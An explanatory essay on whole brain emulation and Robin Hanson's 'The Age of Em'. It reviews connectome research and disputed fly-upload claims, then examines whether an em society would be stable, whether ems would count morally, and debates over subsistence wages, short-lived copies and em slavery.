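# Whether a Society of Emulated Minds Would Be Stable, and Whether Its Members Would Count Morally

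## What an emulated mind is and what a stable society of them would mean

An emulated mind, or em, is a working software copy of a particular human brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its cells and connections, and run the model so that it behaves as the original person would. This is called whole brain emulation, or uploading in science fiction. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain or, despite one company's claim, a fly's. Forecasters have still taken the idea seriously, because workers who were software would upset most of what economists assume about labour. The most detailed forecast is *The Age of Em*, by Robin Hanson (2016), an economist at George Mason University. It describes how ems might work, marry, vote, sue and retire in a society that could arise within about a century.

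Forecasts of this kind usually take for granted that the society would last long enough to have customs worth describing, which is a large assumption. A separate question is whether ems would have experiences and interests of their own, so that what happened to them would matter for their sake.

### From a brain to a running copy

Present scanning methods require a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image every section, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram showing which neurons connect to which. In their survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) point out that modellers need more than the wiring. They must also know how strongly each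 synapse acts and how easily each neuron fires. This requires either molecular detail that electron microscopes mostly miss or recordings made while the brain was alive.

The model turns the map into equations. In a simple version, called the integrate-and-fire neuron, each cell adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total passes a threshold. More detailed versions track the flow of ions through channels in the cell membrane. Nobody knows how much detail a faithful copy needs. Hormones, non-neuronal cells and the slow chemical signals that change how a whole circuit responds may matter, and Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle the question. To run the model, a computer steps the equations forward in time while a real or virtual body supplies sights and sounds and carries out movements.

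They reserve the word "emulation" for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the original, and they call a model that only gets the outputs right a "simulation". Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist would either have the memory or report that it had none.

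An em is a file plus a machine to run it on, and most of the differences between ems and us would follow from that. Whoever controls the file can copy it, and the new em starts with the same childhood memories and skills as the old one, then diverges as their experiences differ. An operator can also pause an em, restore it from a backup or delete it. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of subjective time (time as the em experiences it).

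Faster hardware runs the same mind faster, so subjective time need not match clock time. Hanson expects the cost of running a mind to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times it. His typical em is a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, so one calendar year is 1,000 subjective years for it. Two kilo-ems can meet naturally in virtual reality only if their hardware is no more than about 15 kilometres apart. A signal takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel that distance and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to a kilo-em.

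### How far the technology has come

Mapping has advanced furthest. In September 2026 the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology announced, in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), that an international consortium had mapped the 166,700 neurons in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which took 44 person-years of labour. It is the largest whole-brain connectome so far. Researchers have mapped only samples of mammalian brains. Zanichelli and colleagues list a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with some 120,000 neurons, and about the same volume of human cortex, in which people have fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. Recording lags behind. No team has captured the activity of more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302.

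In early 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, groomed itself and ate. Its chief executive posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly", according to the rebuttal *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Eon's engineers connected a simplified model of about 140,000 fly neurons to an existing virtual body through a handful of output neurons. They chose by hand how strongly those neurons should steer the body, and largely left out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. The walking came from controllers that had learned to imitate real flies.

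Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) then showed in *The digital sphinx* that a lifelike gait proves little. They connected the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body, fed the body's sensor readings into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained a separate network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The combined model walked like a fly, but worms have no legs, so their wiring could not have held the skill. The trained network had done all the learning, and Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's connectome. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that his fly was "not a full blown copy". Hanson advises Eon. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that he reposted a complaint by another adviser,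 Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

Models as big as a human brain already exist, but their size can be misleading. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed, for about five minutes of biological time. The team had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show a single cell, as Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* explains. Its author once thought brain emulation absurd but, after a year of research, expects the first running human brain "likely in the next few decades". Falling costs were a major reason for the change. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that the human checking of a mouse connectome alone would cost $7–21 billion, while the essay now puts the whole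 map at $100 million. But that forecast covers only the map, and the fly shows how far a complete map can be from an emulation.

### Hanson's scenario and its premises

Hanson supposes that the technology has arrived and that making ems is cheap, then uses standard economics, physics and social science to work out what would follow. He assumes that engineers can copy minds but hardly redesign them, because brains are complicated and poorly understood. In his scenario, engineers find only a limited set of useful tweaks, so ems still think and feel much as people do. He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation, so no authority limits the number of copies. He grants that strong global coordination could impose such a limit, but only with intrusive surveillance that would be hard to manage.

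The result is a population of billions, perhaps trillions, in a few hot, crowded cities made up largely of computers and cooling pipes. Because copying makes workers plentiful, wages fall to roughly the cost of running a mind. Most ems descend from the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs, and all the copies of one original form a clan. At any moment most ems are spurs, copies that exist for a short task and then end or retire. Biological humans can no longer earn wages. They live far from the cities, mostly in comfort, on returns from investments in the em economy.

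Hanson expects the em economy to double about once a month. He bases this partly on how long a factory takes to produce its own mass in goods, since factories in an em economy can turn out labour as fast as machines. He also extrapolates from past growth. By his estimates, the forager population doubled about every 250,000 years and the farming population every 1,000 years, while the industrial economy doubles every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up by a factor of about 250 in the first change of era and about 65 in the second. A similar speedup would make the next economy double every three to twelve weeks.

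Hanson also uses history to estimate how long the em era would last. The economy doubled roughly seven to ten times during each of the foraging, farming and industrial eras. If the em economy doubles every one or two months, ten doublings would take ten to twenty months, so he expects the era to last a year or two before something stranger replaces it. He admits that these regularities rest on a few data points and that nobody understands them well.

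Change would seem slow to the ems themselves. A month is 83 subjective years for a kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed, so an economy that doubles monthly would appear to it to grow by less than one per cent a year. Hanson is referring to this slowness when he remarks that their world would seem more stable to ems than ours does to us. Jobs and tools would change little in a working lifetime, but we can't infer from this how likely their society is to collapse.

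Hanson judged that when ems arrive, other artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human-level ability, leaving a substantial period of high demand for em labour. In 2026 it looks more likely that software not derived from any scanned brain will learn to do the same jobs first, in which case ems would enter a market with little use for them. The evidence for this from people who work on emulation is indirect. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* gives Eon's aim as emulation "so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence", which presupposes that superintelligence will exist. A writer in Asimov Press took up the subject hoping that emulation would make AI safer, but has grown less sure of this "given the velocity of AI development". AI might also make emulation arrive sooner, since it already does much of the neuron tracing. Even so, the em society is best read as a forecast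 of what would happen if cheap ems came while human-like minds were still the best workers available.

### Where the assumption of survival enters

The figure of a year or two comes from a pattern in past growth and is not an estimate of how long such a society could avoid disaster. Hanson's method doesn't provide that estimate either, because he aims for a self-consistent scenario, and the parts of a society can fit together well until the day a war breaks out.

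In Hanson's scenario, an em's mind loses its flexibility after a few subjective centuries, and the em can no longer compete with younger ones. It can then retire to a very slow speed, which costs almost nothing, and go on indefinitely. But Hanson writes that a slow retiree's expected lifespan "is limited by em civilization instabilities". He says biological humans are in the same position, and that a collapse or a big revolution could kill both.

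The slower a retired emulation runs, the less time it experiences before a collapse. At a thousandth of human speed, it experiences about 17 hours in two calendar years. If the civilisation collapses at the end of those two years, a retirement meant to last indefinitely will have felt shorter than a day.

To explain what would protect these slow and unproductive people, Hanson compares them to pensioners, whom present-day societies seldom kill or rob. The strong need laws and courts to keep the peace among themselves, and the same institutions protect the weak. That seems reasonable as long as the institutions last. It also means that retirees and biological humans are exposed to whatever risks the em society faces, with little power to reduce them.

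### Three senses of stability

"Would it be stable?" can mean at least three things, and good news about one of them may be no news about the others.

In the plainest sense, a stable society is one that does not destroy itself, whether by war, large-scale theft of minds or a breakdown of order. Any claim of stability needs to specify a period and whether it is measured in calendar time or in the time the ems experience. A kilo-em, which runs about a thousand times faster than a human, would experience one calendar year as about a thousand years. A peaceful transition to a later kind of economy would not count as failure here. Hanson expects his em era to end in some such change.

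Stability can also refer to values. Ems would start out with human motives, but employers and clans would copy the minds that earned the most. Because copying is so quick, a trait that raises earnings could spread through the population in months, and one that takes time away from work could almost vanish. A society might avoid war for ages and still lose its friendship or its curiosity. Hanson expects something milder. In his scenario, large human capacities survive because engineers do not know how to remove them, while inclinations towards art, sex or parenting may weaken. This forecast depends heavily on his premise that minds are hard to redesign. If useful tweaks turned out to be plentiful, selection would have far more variations to act on.

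It is also unclear whether biological humans would survive beside the ems. Hanson thinks their share of the world's wealth would fall even as their total wealth rose fast. They would be rich, but slower and fewer than the ems and unable to earn a living. If the ems stopped honouring humans' property rights, humans could lose everything, perhaps with little effect on the em economy.

Measures that help with one problem can worsen another. A government strong enough to prevent every war might do so by allowing only obedient minds to copy themselves, in which case the society would survive but lose its values. A cap on copying would slow selection and might keep biological humans from becoming so small a minority, but the surveillance needed to enforce it would also help anyone planning a coup.

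### Why moral status is a separate question

None of this settles whether ems would be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. A society of ems without any experiences could avoid war, keep its habits and leave biological humans in peace. Hanson mostly sets consciousness aside, which he can do in an economic forecast because an em that works and bargains like a person affects wages whether or not it feels anything. Zanichelli and colleagues also leave consciousness out of their survey, along with the preservation of personality. The worm that walked like a fly is a reason not to infer consciousness from behaviour, since the right outputs can come from the wrong machinery. An employer might not care about that, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether an em can suffer.

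Hanson does need an answer when he moves from forecasting the em world to judging it. He thinks it does well by a utilitarian standard based on how many creatures find their lives worth living, and ems add to that number only if they have lives in the relevant sense.

Moral status also changes how much each kind of stability is worth. If ems are moral patients, the collapse of their society kills billions of them or more. If they are not, the collapse is a loss of equipment, terrible mainly for the biological humans who live off the society's earnings. The worth of stable values also depends on moral status, because selection might remove whatever makes an em matter morally while leaving the cities working. Moral status also affects what biological humans may do to protect themselves, since deleting every copy of a rebellious clan is a massacre if ems are persons but sensible maintenance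 if they are machinery.

Ems' beliefs about themselves could also affect stability, whether or not those beliefs are true. If ems believe they are persons but the law treats them as property, they have a motive for the kind of revolution that Hanson thinks could kill both retirees and biological humans.

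## Why copying pushes wages down to the cost of running a mind

Most ems in Hanson's scenario earn a subsistence wage, which barely covers the hardware, energy, cooling and communication that keep them running. If an em earns more than it costs to run, then the em, an investor or an employer can gain by paying for another copy to do the same job. Each new copy adds competition and lowers pay for that job a little, so copying continues until pay no longer exceeds the running cost.

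Thomas Malthus made a similar argument about people in 1798. He argued that if a population can grow faster than output, wages fall until they barely support life. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University and one of Hanson's sharpest critics, thinks this theory would hold once minds could be copied like software, though he wrote on the economics website Econlib that it has been a "colossal failure" for centuries as a theory of biological humans.

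### From one contract lawyer to a whole economy

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considered an em who practises contract law. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. She has no strong feelings about having more of herself around, so she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its earnings would cover some minimum standard of living. If lawyers earn well above her minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay it from its wages, so she needs no savings to multiply.

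She keeps agreeing until lawyers' pay has dropped to her minimum. Other lawyers can't protect themselves by refusing to be copied, because her copies will do the work for less. Hanson concluded that pay would fall close to the lowest wage any one capable em lawyer would accept. Many existing lawyers would lose their jobs even as the number of lawyers rose, and a large fraction of the profession would be copies of one person. Lenders could finance copies while they learned trades in which no em had any training, so pay would fall there too, but more slowly.

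Hanson thought wages could stop falling if every capable em refused to make further copies at the going wage, or if pay got so low that a poorer em would work too badly to cover even its reduced costs. He didn't expect the refusals to hold, because lenders would look for the few capable people willing to accept the least. Wages would then end up near the cost of running an em, far below what most people today would tolerate.

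A few years later, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* put the argument into a standard growth model. It covers any machine that can replace a human worker, including ems. Investors can buy ordinary computers, which help workers, or machine workers. They put money into whichever earns more until both earn the same, and this ties the wage of a machine worker to the price of computers. If interest rates hold steady and that price halves every two years, wages also halve every two years. While machine workers are still too expensive to build, wages rise with output per person, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. In the model, machines can therefore raise human wages for a long time before they cut them.

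In the book, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time engineers have scanned about 1,000 humans and found about 1,000 useful mind tweaks. The number of scans and tweaks matters because pay falls only if good workers have good rivals. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a type of job would come down to the cost of running the em, plus the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. If a million copies share the cost of one education, training adds almost nothing to each copy's wage. But if only one of the scanned people is any good at the job, that person's clan can charge a great deal.

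Most of the extra pay for talent would disappear too, because the best lawyer would be as easy to copy as the worst. Lawyers would no longer cost much more than janitors, so employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose an em costs 1 dollar an hour to run, including rent on its hardware, and the first ems in some line of work earn 50 dollars an hour. Suppose also that tools, buildings and land stay fixed, and that when the workforce grows to N times its starting size, the hourly wage becomes 50 dollars times N to the power of minus 0.3. Each doubling of the workforce then cuts pay by about 19 per cent, because each worker has fewer tools to use and the most valuable tasks are already being done.

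| Workforce (start = 1) | Hourly wage | Total pay (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 1 |
| 10 | about $25 | 5 |
| 1,000 | about $6.30 | 126 |
| 100,000 | about $1.60 | 3,160 |
| 460,000 | $1 | 9,200 |

With 100,000 times as many workers, one more copy still earns about 60 cents an hour more than it costs, so somebody will make it. Copying stops once the workforce has grown about 460,000-fold, which takes just under 19 doublings. A human population that doubled every 25 years would need about 470 years to grow that much, giving inventors centuries to make each worker more productive. Factories producing em hardware could make the same growth possible far sooner.

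Each worker's pay falls by 98 per cent, while total pay rises 9,200-fold. In this kind of model, the income of those who own the tools and land rises by the same factor. Biological humans could therefore grow rich on their investments even though their labour would earn only a dollar an hour, too little to feed them.

### When the tools multiply as well

Ems would build factories as well as copies, so it is unrealistic to assume a fixed supply of tools. Barnett (2025) worked out what changes when that supply grows, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can substitute for human workers in every task, and cheap ems would also do that.

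Barnett starts from a textbook formula in which output equals A × L^a × K^b, where A is the level of technology, L is labour, and K is capital such as factories and roads. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If a and b add up to one, doubling both labour and capital doubles output and leaves the wage unchanged. In the invented example, a thousand times as many ems with a thousand times as many tools would still earn 50 dollars an hour each.

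The wage depends on how investors divide their money between copies and tools, as well as on copying itself. When an em earns 50 dollars an hour and costs 1 to run, copies are a much better investment than tools, so the workforce grows faster than the stock of tools. Tools then become scarcer relative to workers and earn more, which draws money back to them. This continues until another dollar earns the same in either. The wage then equals the cost of running an em, including what the money tied up in its hardware could have earned elsewhere. Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result for AI in *We Won't be Missed*, where wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources. In a fast-growing economy, returns elsewhere could be very high, so an em might earn much more than a dollar an hour and still have nothing left after paying for its hardware.

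Cheaper computers would lower the wage further, and so might inputs in fixed supply. Barnett adds a fixed quantity of land to the formula. The three exponents add up to one, so those on labour and capital add up to less than one. Doubling workers and tools together therefore less than doubles output, and the wage falls. This is roughly what happened for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, when more farmers had to share the same fields. Energy could have the same effect as land in an em economy, since computers need a lot of it and its supply has physical limits.

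Scarce land lowers wages more slowly when production depends less on land. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the exponents are 0.7 for labour, 0.2 for capital and 0.1 for land. If workers and tools both grow a thousandfold, the wage falls from 50 dollars to about 25, compared with 6.30 when the tools were fixed. If both double every month for two years, as long as Hanson expects the whole em era to last, the wage is still about 9.50. Scarce land therefore acts too slowly to cause most of the fall in wages within that era. A fast fall has to come mainly from ems multiplying faster than their tools and from computers getting cheaper. Scarcity also makes ems more expensive to run, because they need space and power.

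Better technology pushes wages up, and Barnett thinks it could keep them up for many years after general AI arrives, but not for ever. Productivity growth of one per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, he expects scarce inputs to push wages down. He guesses there is about a one in three chance that human wages will crash below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century.

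When all workers are human, pay below subsistence starves some of them, which shrinks the supply of labour and raises pay again. Emulated workers run on electricity, so they can keep working for less than a human needs to live on, and wages can fall to the cost of running them. They may also bid up the price of land that could hold either crops or computers, making food more expensive while human pay falls. Economists often answer worries about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which shows that both sides gain from trade when each specialises in what it gives up least to produce. Barnett points out that humans could gain from such trade and still earn too little to feed themselves.

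### What could keep wages up

Hanson states two assumptions in a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib. Enough ems must be willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and they must not have organised to avoid competing with one another. The result also depends on no government effectively limiting copying.

Willing people seem the easiest to find. The argument works even if most people would hate the idea, because copies of a few who accept it can fill a profession. Those few have to be good at the work, and some trades may have only one outstanding candidate among the first scans. But investors would have a strong reason to search the world's eight billion people for suitable candidates.

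In *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, the economist Eli Dourado accepts that wages would fall to the cost of renting a machine to do the same job. But he doubts that customers would want so many ems, because ems, unlike software that books a flight, would expect politeness, resent constant monitoring and have moral claims on the people who used them. If he is right, investors would sooner run out of profitable copies to make, so there would be fewer ems, but their pay would be no higher.

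A cartel could raise pay, at least for a while. Suppose every clan agrees to charge 10 dollars an hour for lawyers who cost 1 dollar an hour to run. A clan that secretly charges 9 can place thousands of extra copies and make 8 dollars an hour on each. In Hanson's scenario, most wages go to about 1,000 clans that know one another well, so they could collude more easily than millions of unrelated workers can. But a single able clan can ruin the agreement by staying out. Hanson also expects some ems to let anyone copy and run them, and no cartel could keep pay high in a job that such an em did well.

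A clan would also have to stop its own members from undercutting its wages, a problem readers debated on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. One commenter imagined every free block of computing time going to the highest bidder. In that scenario, ems who would rather live than die bid everything they earn, so any em with a surplus loses its job to a copy that asks for a cent less. A clan could forbid its members to undercut one another, but the commenter wondered why an em facing deletion would obey. A single defector could start a new clan of copies that work for less.

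Hanson evidently replied that clans need such contracts to survive. The clan pays for training and marketing in return for a share of each copy's wages, so a copy can't accept a job that pays only the cost of its hardware. Clans that fail to collect go bankrupt. This is a good reason to expect employers to pay more than the hardware costs, but a weaker reason to expect ems to live comfortably, since the extra money repays the clan's expenses. Enforcement is still a problem, although lenders could help. In 1994 Hanson suggested that they might refuse credit to an em if any other copy in its family had deliberately defaulted.

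A government could cap copying or tax it. In the fixed-tools example, a tax of 1 dollar an hour on each running em would raise the cost of running it to 2 dollars an hour. The workforce would stop growing at about 46,000 times its original size, a tenth of what it would otherwise reach. Ems would earn twice as much but keep none of the difference unless the government gave it back to them. Hanson preferred taxes to bans and wanted the money to go to people who lost their livelihoods. He conceded that, if each copy is counted separately, this would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

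Minimum wages would have the same problem as any local limit. Hanson told Gizmodo that places that imposed them would be at a competitive disadvantage, and that a higher minimum would give employers more reason to hide copies. A limit would work only if it applied nearly everywhere and surveillance was strong enough to find hidden copies. If a government could enforce such a limit, it would probably be the surest way to keep em pay well above running cost, because it would not depend on every clan resisting the temptation to cheat.

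### One per cent or fifty

Ems who earn within a factor of four of their running cost could lead very different lives. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book on his blog Bayesian Investor, asked whether ems would earn 50 per cent more than subsistence or 1 per cent more. He thought the book hinted at 50. Someone who was evidently Hanson replied below the review, conceding that he should have been clearer and guessing that 10 per cent was typical, with variation between individuals. A commenter on Overcoming Bias remembered the book giving a figure of about double the hardware cost. Training may explain part of the gap between that figure and the 10 per cent, because it raises the wage above hardware cost without making the em any better off.

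The margin between an em's wage and its running costs determines how much time it can spend off work. If an em earns 50 per cent more per working hour than an hour of running costs, it can spend a third of its running time off work and still break even. At a margin of 10 per cent, that share falls to about an eleventh, and at 1 per cent to about a hundredth. This time off has to include sleep, unless "subsistence" already covers it.

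An em's margin also determines how well it can survive a bad month. Hanson expects ems to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware. If those were the only costs, a 2 per cent rise in the price of energy and cooling would wipe out a 1 per cent margin. A 10 per cent margin would last until the price had risen by 20 per cent, and a 50 per cent margin until it had doubled. Ems who couldn't pay might pause themselves and wait, since storing a file costs very little. But a society seems easier to upset if an ordinary power shortage forces billions of people to stop running than if they can draw on savings.

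McCluskey also thinks describing ems as rich people with high living expenses is at least as reasonable as calling them poor. An em with little spare income can still have a very comfortable virtual home, because scenery costs little compared with running a mind. But having so little to spare leaves the em exposed to a rise in prices.

### Would the economy double every month?

Caplan largely accepts the wage argument. After a conversation with Hanson, he reported on Econlib that they nearly agreed: intelligent machines would earn only their subsistence, while humans would consume far more. He objects to the monthly doubling of the economy, which would make it 4,096 times bigger after a year. Hanson said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that slow human population growth is a big limit on today's economy, and copying would remove that limit.

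Caplan calls this the book's "single craziest claim" in his main critique of it, on Econlib (2016). Part of Hanson's evidence is a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long to make, the printer could still reproduce itself in five weeks. Caplan replies that a real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks. Zoning rules alone could slow construction, and natural resources and good locations would run short. If ems were bad at any crucial task, everyone would have to wait for biological humans to do it. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. He gives almost no weight to Hanson's extrapolation from earlier eras, because he thinks nearly all fantastic claims turn out to be false.

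Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) that the same reasoning would have ruled out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people overcame them. He also thinks the first city or nation to overcome such obstacles might quickly dominate the world, and that prospect would give places a strong reason to try.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks bottlenecks always hold growth to its present rate, but it doesn't establish a doubling time of one month. Extrapolation from past eras has also given one disappointing result already. In the paper with the growth model, Hanson cited his own projection that the economy would switch to doubling every one or two years around 2025. He attached large uncertainties to it, and no such switch had happened by 2026.

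The growth model supports a position between Hanson's and Caplan's. With settings that Hanson calls conservative, machine workers cut the doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. If work worth 5 per cent of output stays exclusively human, the doubling time is 27 months. That is still much faster than Caplan would believe, but the model assumes that plenty of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another, which makes bottlenecks fairly mild. Other economists treat bottlenecks as harder to overcome. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* connects them to Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors that improve slowly take up a growing share of the economy, so essential work that is hard to improve limits overall growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, describes a paper by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which such "weak links" leave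 output only 4 per cent higher by 2040. That estimate is for AI. Cheap ems would remove one very large weak link, the shortage of skilled people, but nobody knows how much the next one would limit growth.

Em wages could fall to running cost even if Caplan is right about growth. If factories, power stations and building permits are the bottleneck, more and more ems have to share them and each produces less. If em hardware is the bottleneck, its rent stays high and good wages go to its owners. The growth rate matters more for how long the society has to last than for wages. Hanson's estimate of a year or two comes from the same comparison with earlier eras as his fast growth rate. If the economy doubled every 18 months instead, ten doublings would take 15 years, and a kilo-em would live through 15,000 subjective years.

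## Working lives: long hours, short-lived copies and the question of slavery

Ems who earn little more than they cost to run can't afford much time off. Hanson expects most of them to be workaholics who work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. Six such days make a 72-hour week, and he points out on Overcoming Bias that men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. Ems would have much more pleasant surroundings than nineteenth-century mill workers, since most would work in virtual offices and need never be hungry or ill.

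Hanson also expects most ems to be fairly old, because employers would prefer minds near the age when productivity peaks, which he puts at 50 or more subjective years. Human workers age past that peak, but an employer could train one em for decades, save it at its best and copy it a million times. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes employers doing the same with entire teams that have worked well together. Hanson thinks that in the largest labour markets, teammates would start together, mostly socialise with one another, and end or retire together. An em could also get a good idea of how its own life would go by watching older copies of itself in the same job.

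Careers end when minds grow inflexible. Hanson's book says this would take a few subjective centuries, but his summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy gives a useful career of perhaps one century. A kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human, would complete that century in about five calendar weeks. If it then retired to human speed, its running costs would fall about a thousandfold. Savings that could pay for one calendar day at its working speed would last 1,000 days in retirement, longer than Hanson expects the whole em era to last.

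### What a spur saves

Spurs, the copies made for one short task, would do most of the work. Many of those tasks would take a subjective hour, which is 3.6 seconds of real time for an em running at a thousand times human speed.

Suppose it costs 1 dollar to run an em for a subjective hour. An em that works 12 hours in 24 must pay for all 24, so each hour of its work costs 2 dollars. A spur can start from a copy saved after a good night's sleep, do the job and stop, so each hour of its work costs 1 dollar. If the long-lived em also takes one day off a week and four weeks off a year, each of its working hours costs about 2.50 dollars. It may also have to save for retirement, which a spur that ends doesn't need. Hanson puts the overall saving at a factor of two or three.

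When a spur ends, its employer loses what it learned. Hanson wrote in a comment below Caplan's main critique that workers in many jobs gradually learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers. A lawyer who will advise the same client for years therefore has a reason to keep running, but she can send a spur to check one contract. Forgetting is sometimes useful. A police spur could search private files, report only whether it had found a crime and then end, so nobody else would learn what the files contained.

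Spurs would also hold down the pay of ems that keep running. If a job needs no memory of earlier days, spurs would do it for about 1 dollar an hour, and an em that needs 2 dollars to pay for its nights as well would lose the work. Long-lived ems would have to find jobs in which experience makes them about twice as productive, or live partly on a share of their spurs' earnings. Minds with no evenings, holidays or chance of changing jobs would therefore do most of the society's work. Hanson thinks ems would accept this because they would see a spur's end as a part of their own life that they choose not to remember. But a spur that changed its mind halfway through the task would have very little power to refuse.

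### Caplan's case for expecting slavery

Caplan (2016) expects a large majority of ems to be effectively slaves, with little human personality. He thinks most people wouldn't regard ems as human, so legal systems wouldn't protect them. The first owners would decide which brains to copy and what situation each copy woke up in. If neither law nor conscience stopped them, they would do whatever was most profitable.

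Caplan thinks terror would be an effective way to motivate emulated workers. Hanson's book had argued that pain is probably not much use for motivating workers in advanced industries, because employers there hardly ever use it. Caplan answered that employers avoid it because their workers would quit. He gave the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, feared execution if they failed, and built a bomb quickly. Hanson objected that Soviet and Nazi slave labourers had been unproductive. Caplan agreed, but replied that the labour camps existed mainly to crush hated enemies, so output came second.

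He also argues that past slave owners often added rewards to their threats because they didn't know how much each slave could do. An owner who threatens to execute everyone who produces less than the top tenth has to kill nine slaves in ten. An owner of ems could run a few dozen copies of one mind, threaten them with death and record the best they can do. Every later copy would then have to meet a target its owner knew it could reach, or suffer horrible pain.

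Caplan sees little risk of organised rebellion, because owners would breed ems for docility as farmers breed animals. He also doubts that ems would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome, in which biological humans are fabulously rich and safe. His forecast requires only that an em respond to threats as the original person would, whether or not it is conscious.

### How much an owner would gain

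Hanson's main economic answer is that enslaving workers brings little gain when free labour is cheap. Suppose a free em earns $1.10 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Someone who enslaves it gains at most 10 cents an hour. If guards and punishments cost more than that, or if misery cuts the em's output by a tenth, the owner would do better to hire a free em. A commenter on Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* connected this with the economist Evsey Domar, whose model implies that nobody needs slaves when free workers earn barely enough to live on.

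This argument works only once wages have fallen. If the first ems in a profession could earn 50 dollars an hour and cost 1 dollar an hour to run, an owner who paid them nothing would keep 49 dollars an hour. The temptation to enslave ems is therefore greatest at the beginning, when biological humans would still be deciding how the law should treat them. Laws passed then to protect these profits could stay in force after the profits had disappeared.

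The argument also assumes that fear doesn't raise output. If terror made an em 20 per cent more productive, an hour of its work would bring in 1.32 dollars instead of 1.10, and the owner would have 32 cents to spend on enforcement or keep as profit. In a market this competitive, employers who relied on goodwill might go out of business.

Much therefore depends on whether fear makes people work better. Hanson argues that threats of pain help only with the most routine and physical labour, and that employers who want creativity, initiative or careful thought look for other ways to motivate people. He compares ems to the few hundred most productive people alive and suggests that torture would not make such people more productive in the long run, but Caplan thinks it would if they couldn't quit.

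Neither man has strong evidence on this point. The most productive people today are free to leave, so little can be inferred from their habits about how they would work as prisoners. The Soviet bomb project is a single case, and its success has several possible explanations, including stolen American designs and enormous resources. American scientists who were free to resign had already built a bomb in about three years.

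Peter McCluskey, who also reviewed Hanson's book, doubted in a comment on Caplan's post that owners could watch fast ems closely enough. A biological human who checked on a kilo-em once a day would see it about once every three years of the em's subjective time. McCluskey compared such workers to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. He expected firms under close human control to lose to firms that let em managers make their own decisions. Owners could appoint em overseers, but McCluskey thought em managers would feel the same empathy for their workers as human managers do. This objection seems weaker than the one about speed, since human overseers ran slave plantations.

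Owners might also find substitutes for constant watching. Hanson expects ems to agree to occasional tests in simulations they can't tell from reality, which would make them behave loyally whenever something unusual happened. The commenter who mentioned Domar suggested a crueller method, in which an owner raises one em under severe punishment, copies it and only pretends that the punishment will continue. The owner would then have to create the fear only once for all the copies.

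### What the research on slavery supports

Caplan had told Hanson to read the literature on slavery. In summarizing it, Hanson treats owning a person as holding separate rights over that person's actions, income and pain. On galleys and cotton plantations, owners controlled nearly everything and used pain to force people to do work they hated. Domestic slaves and those in complex jobs usually had more freedom, suffered pain less often and could keep some income, which a few eventually used to buy their freedom. Many slaves in cities in the American South paid their owners a fixed sum, a percentage of their earnings or both. An owner could also sell a slave's freedom to the slave or the slave's associates, often on credit.

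Slave owners who could legally use as much pain as they liked often used little when a job needed intelligence or initiative, or when a slave had good chances of sabotage. This pattern mostly supports Hanson, who expects most em jobs to be complex. But he also concludes that plantation slaves probably produced more under threat of pain, and he expects full control to be the most efficient arrangement for some em jobs. He estimates that about 0.3 per cent of people are slaves today, and the same share of a trillion ems would be three billion.

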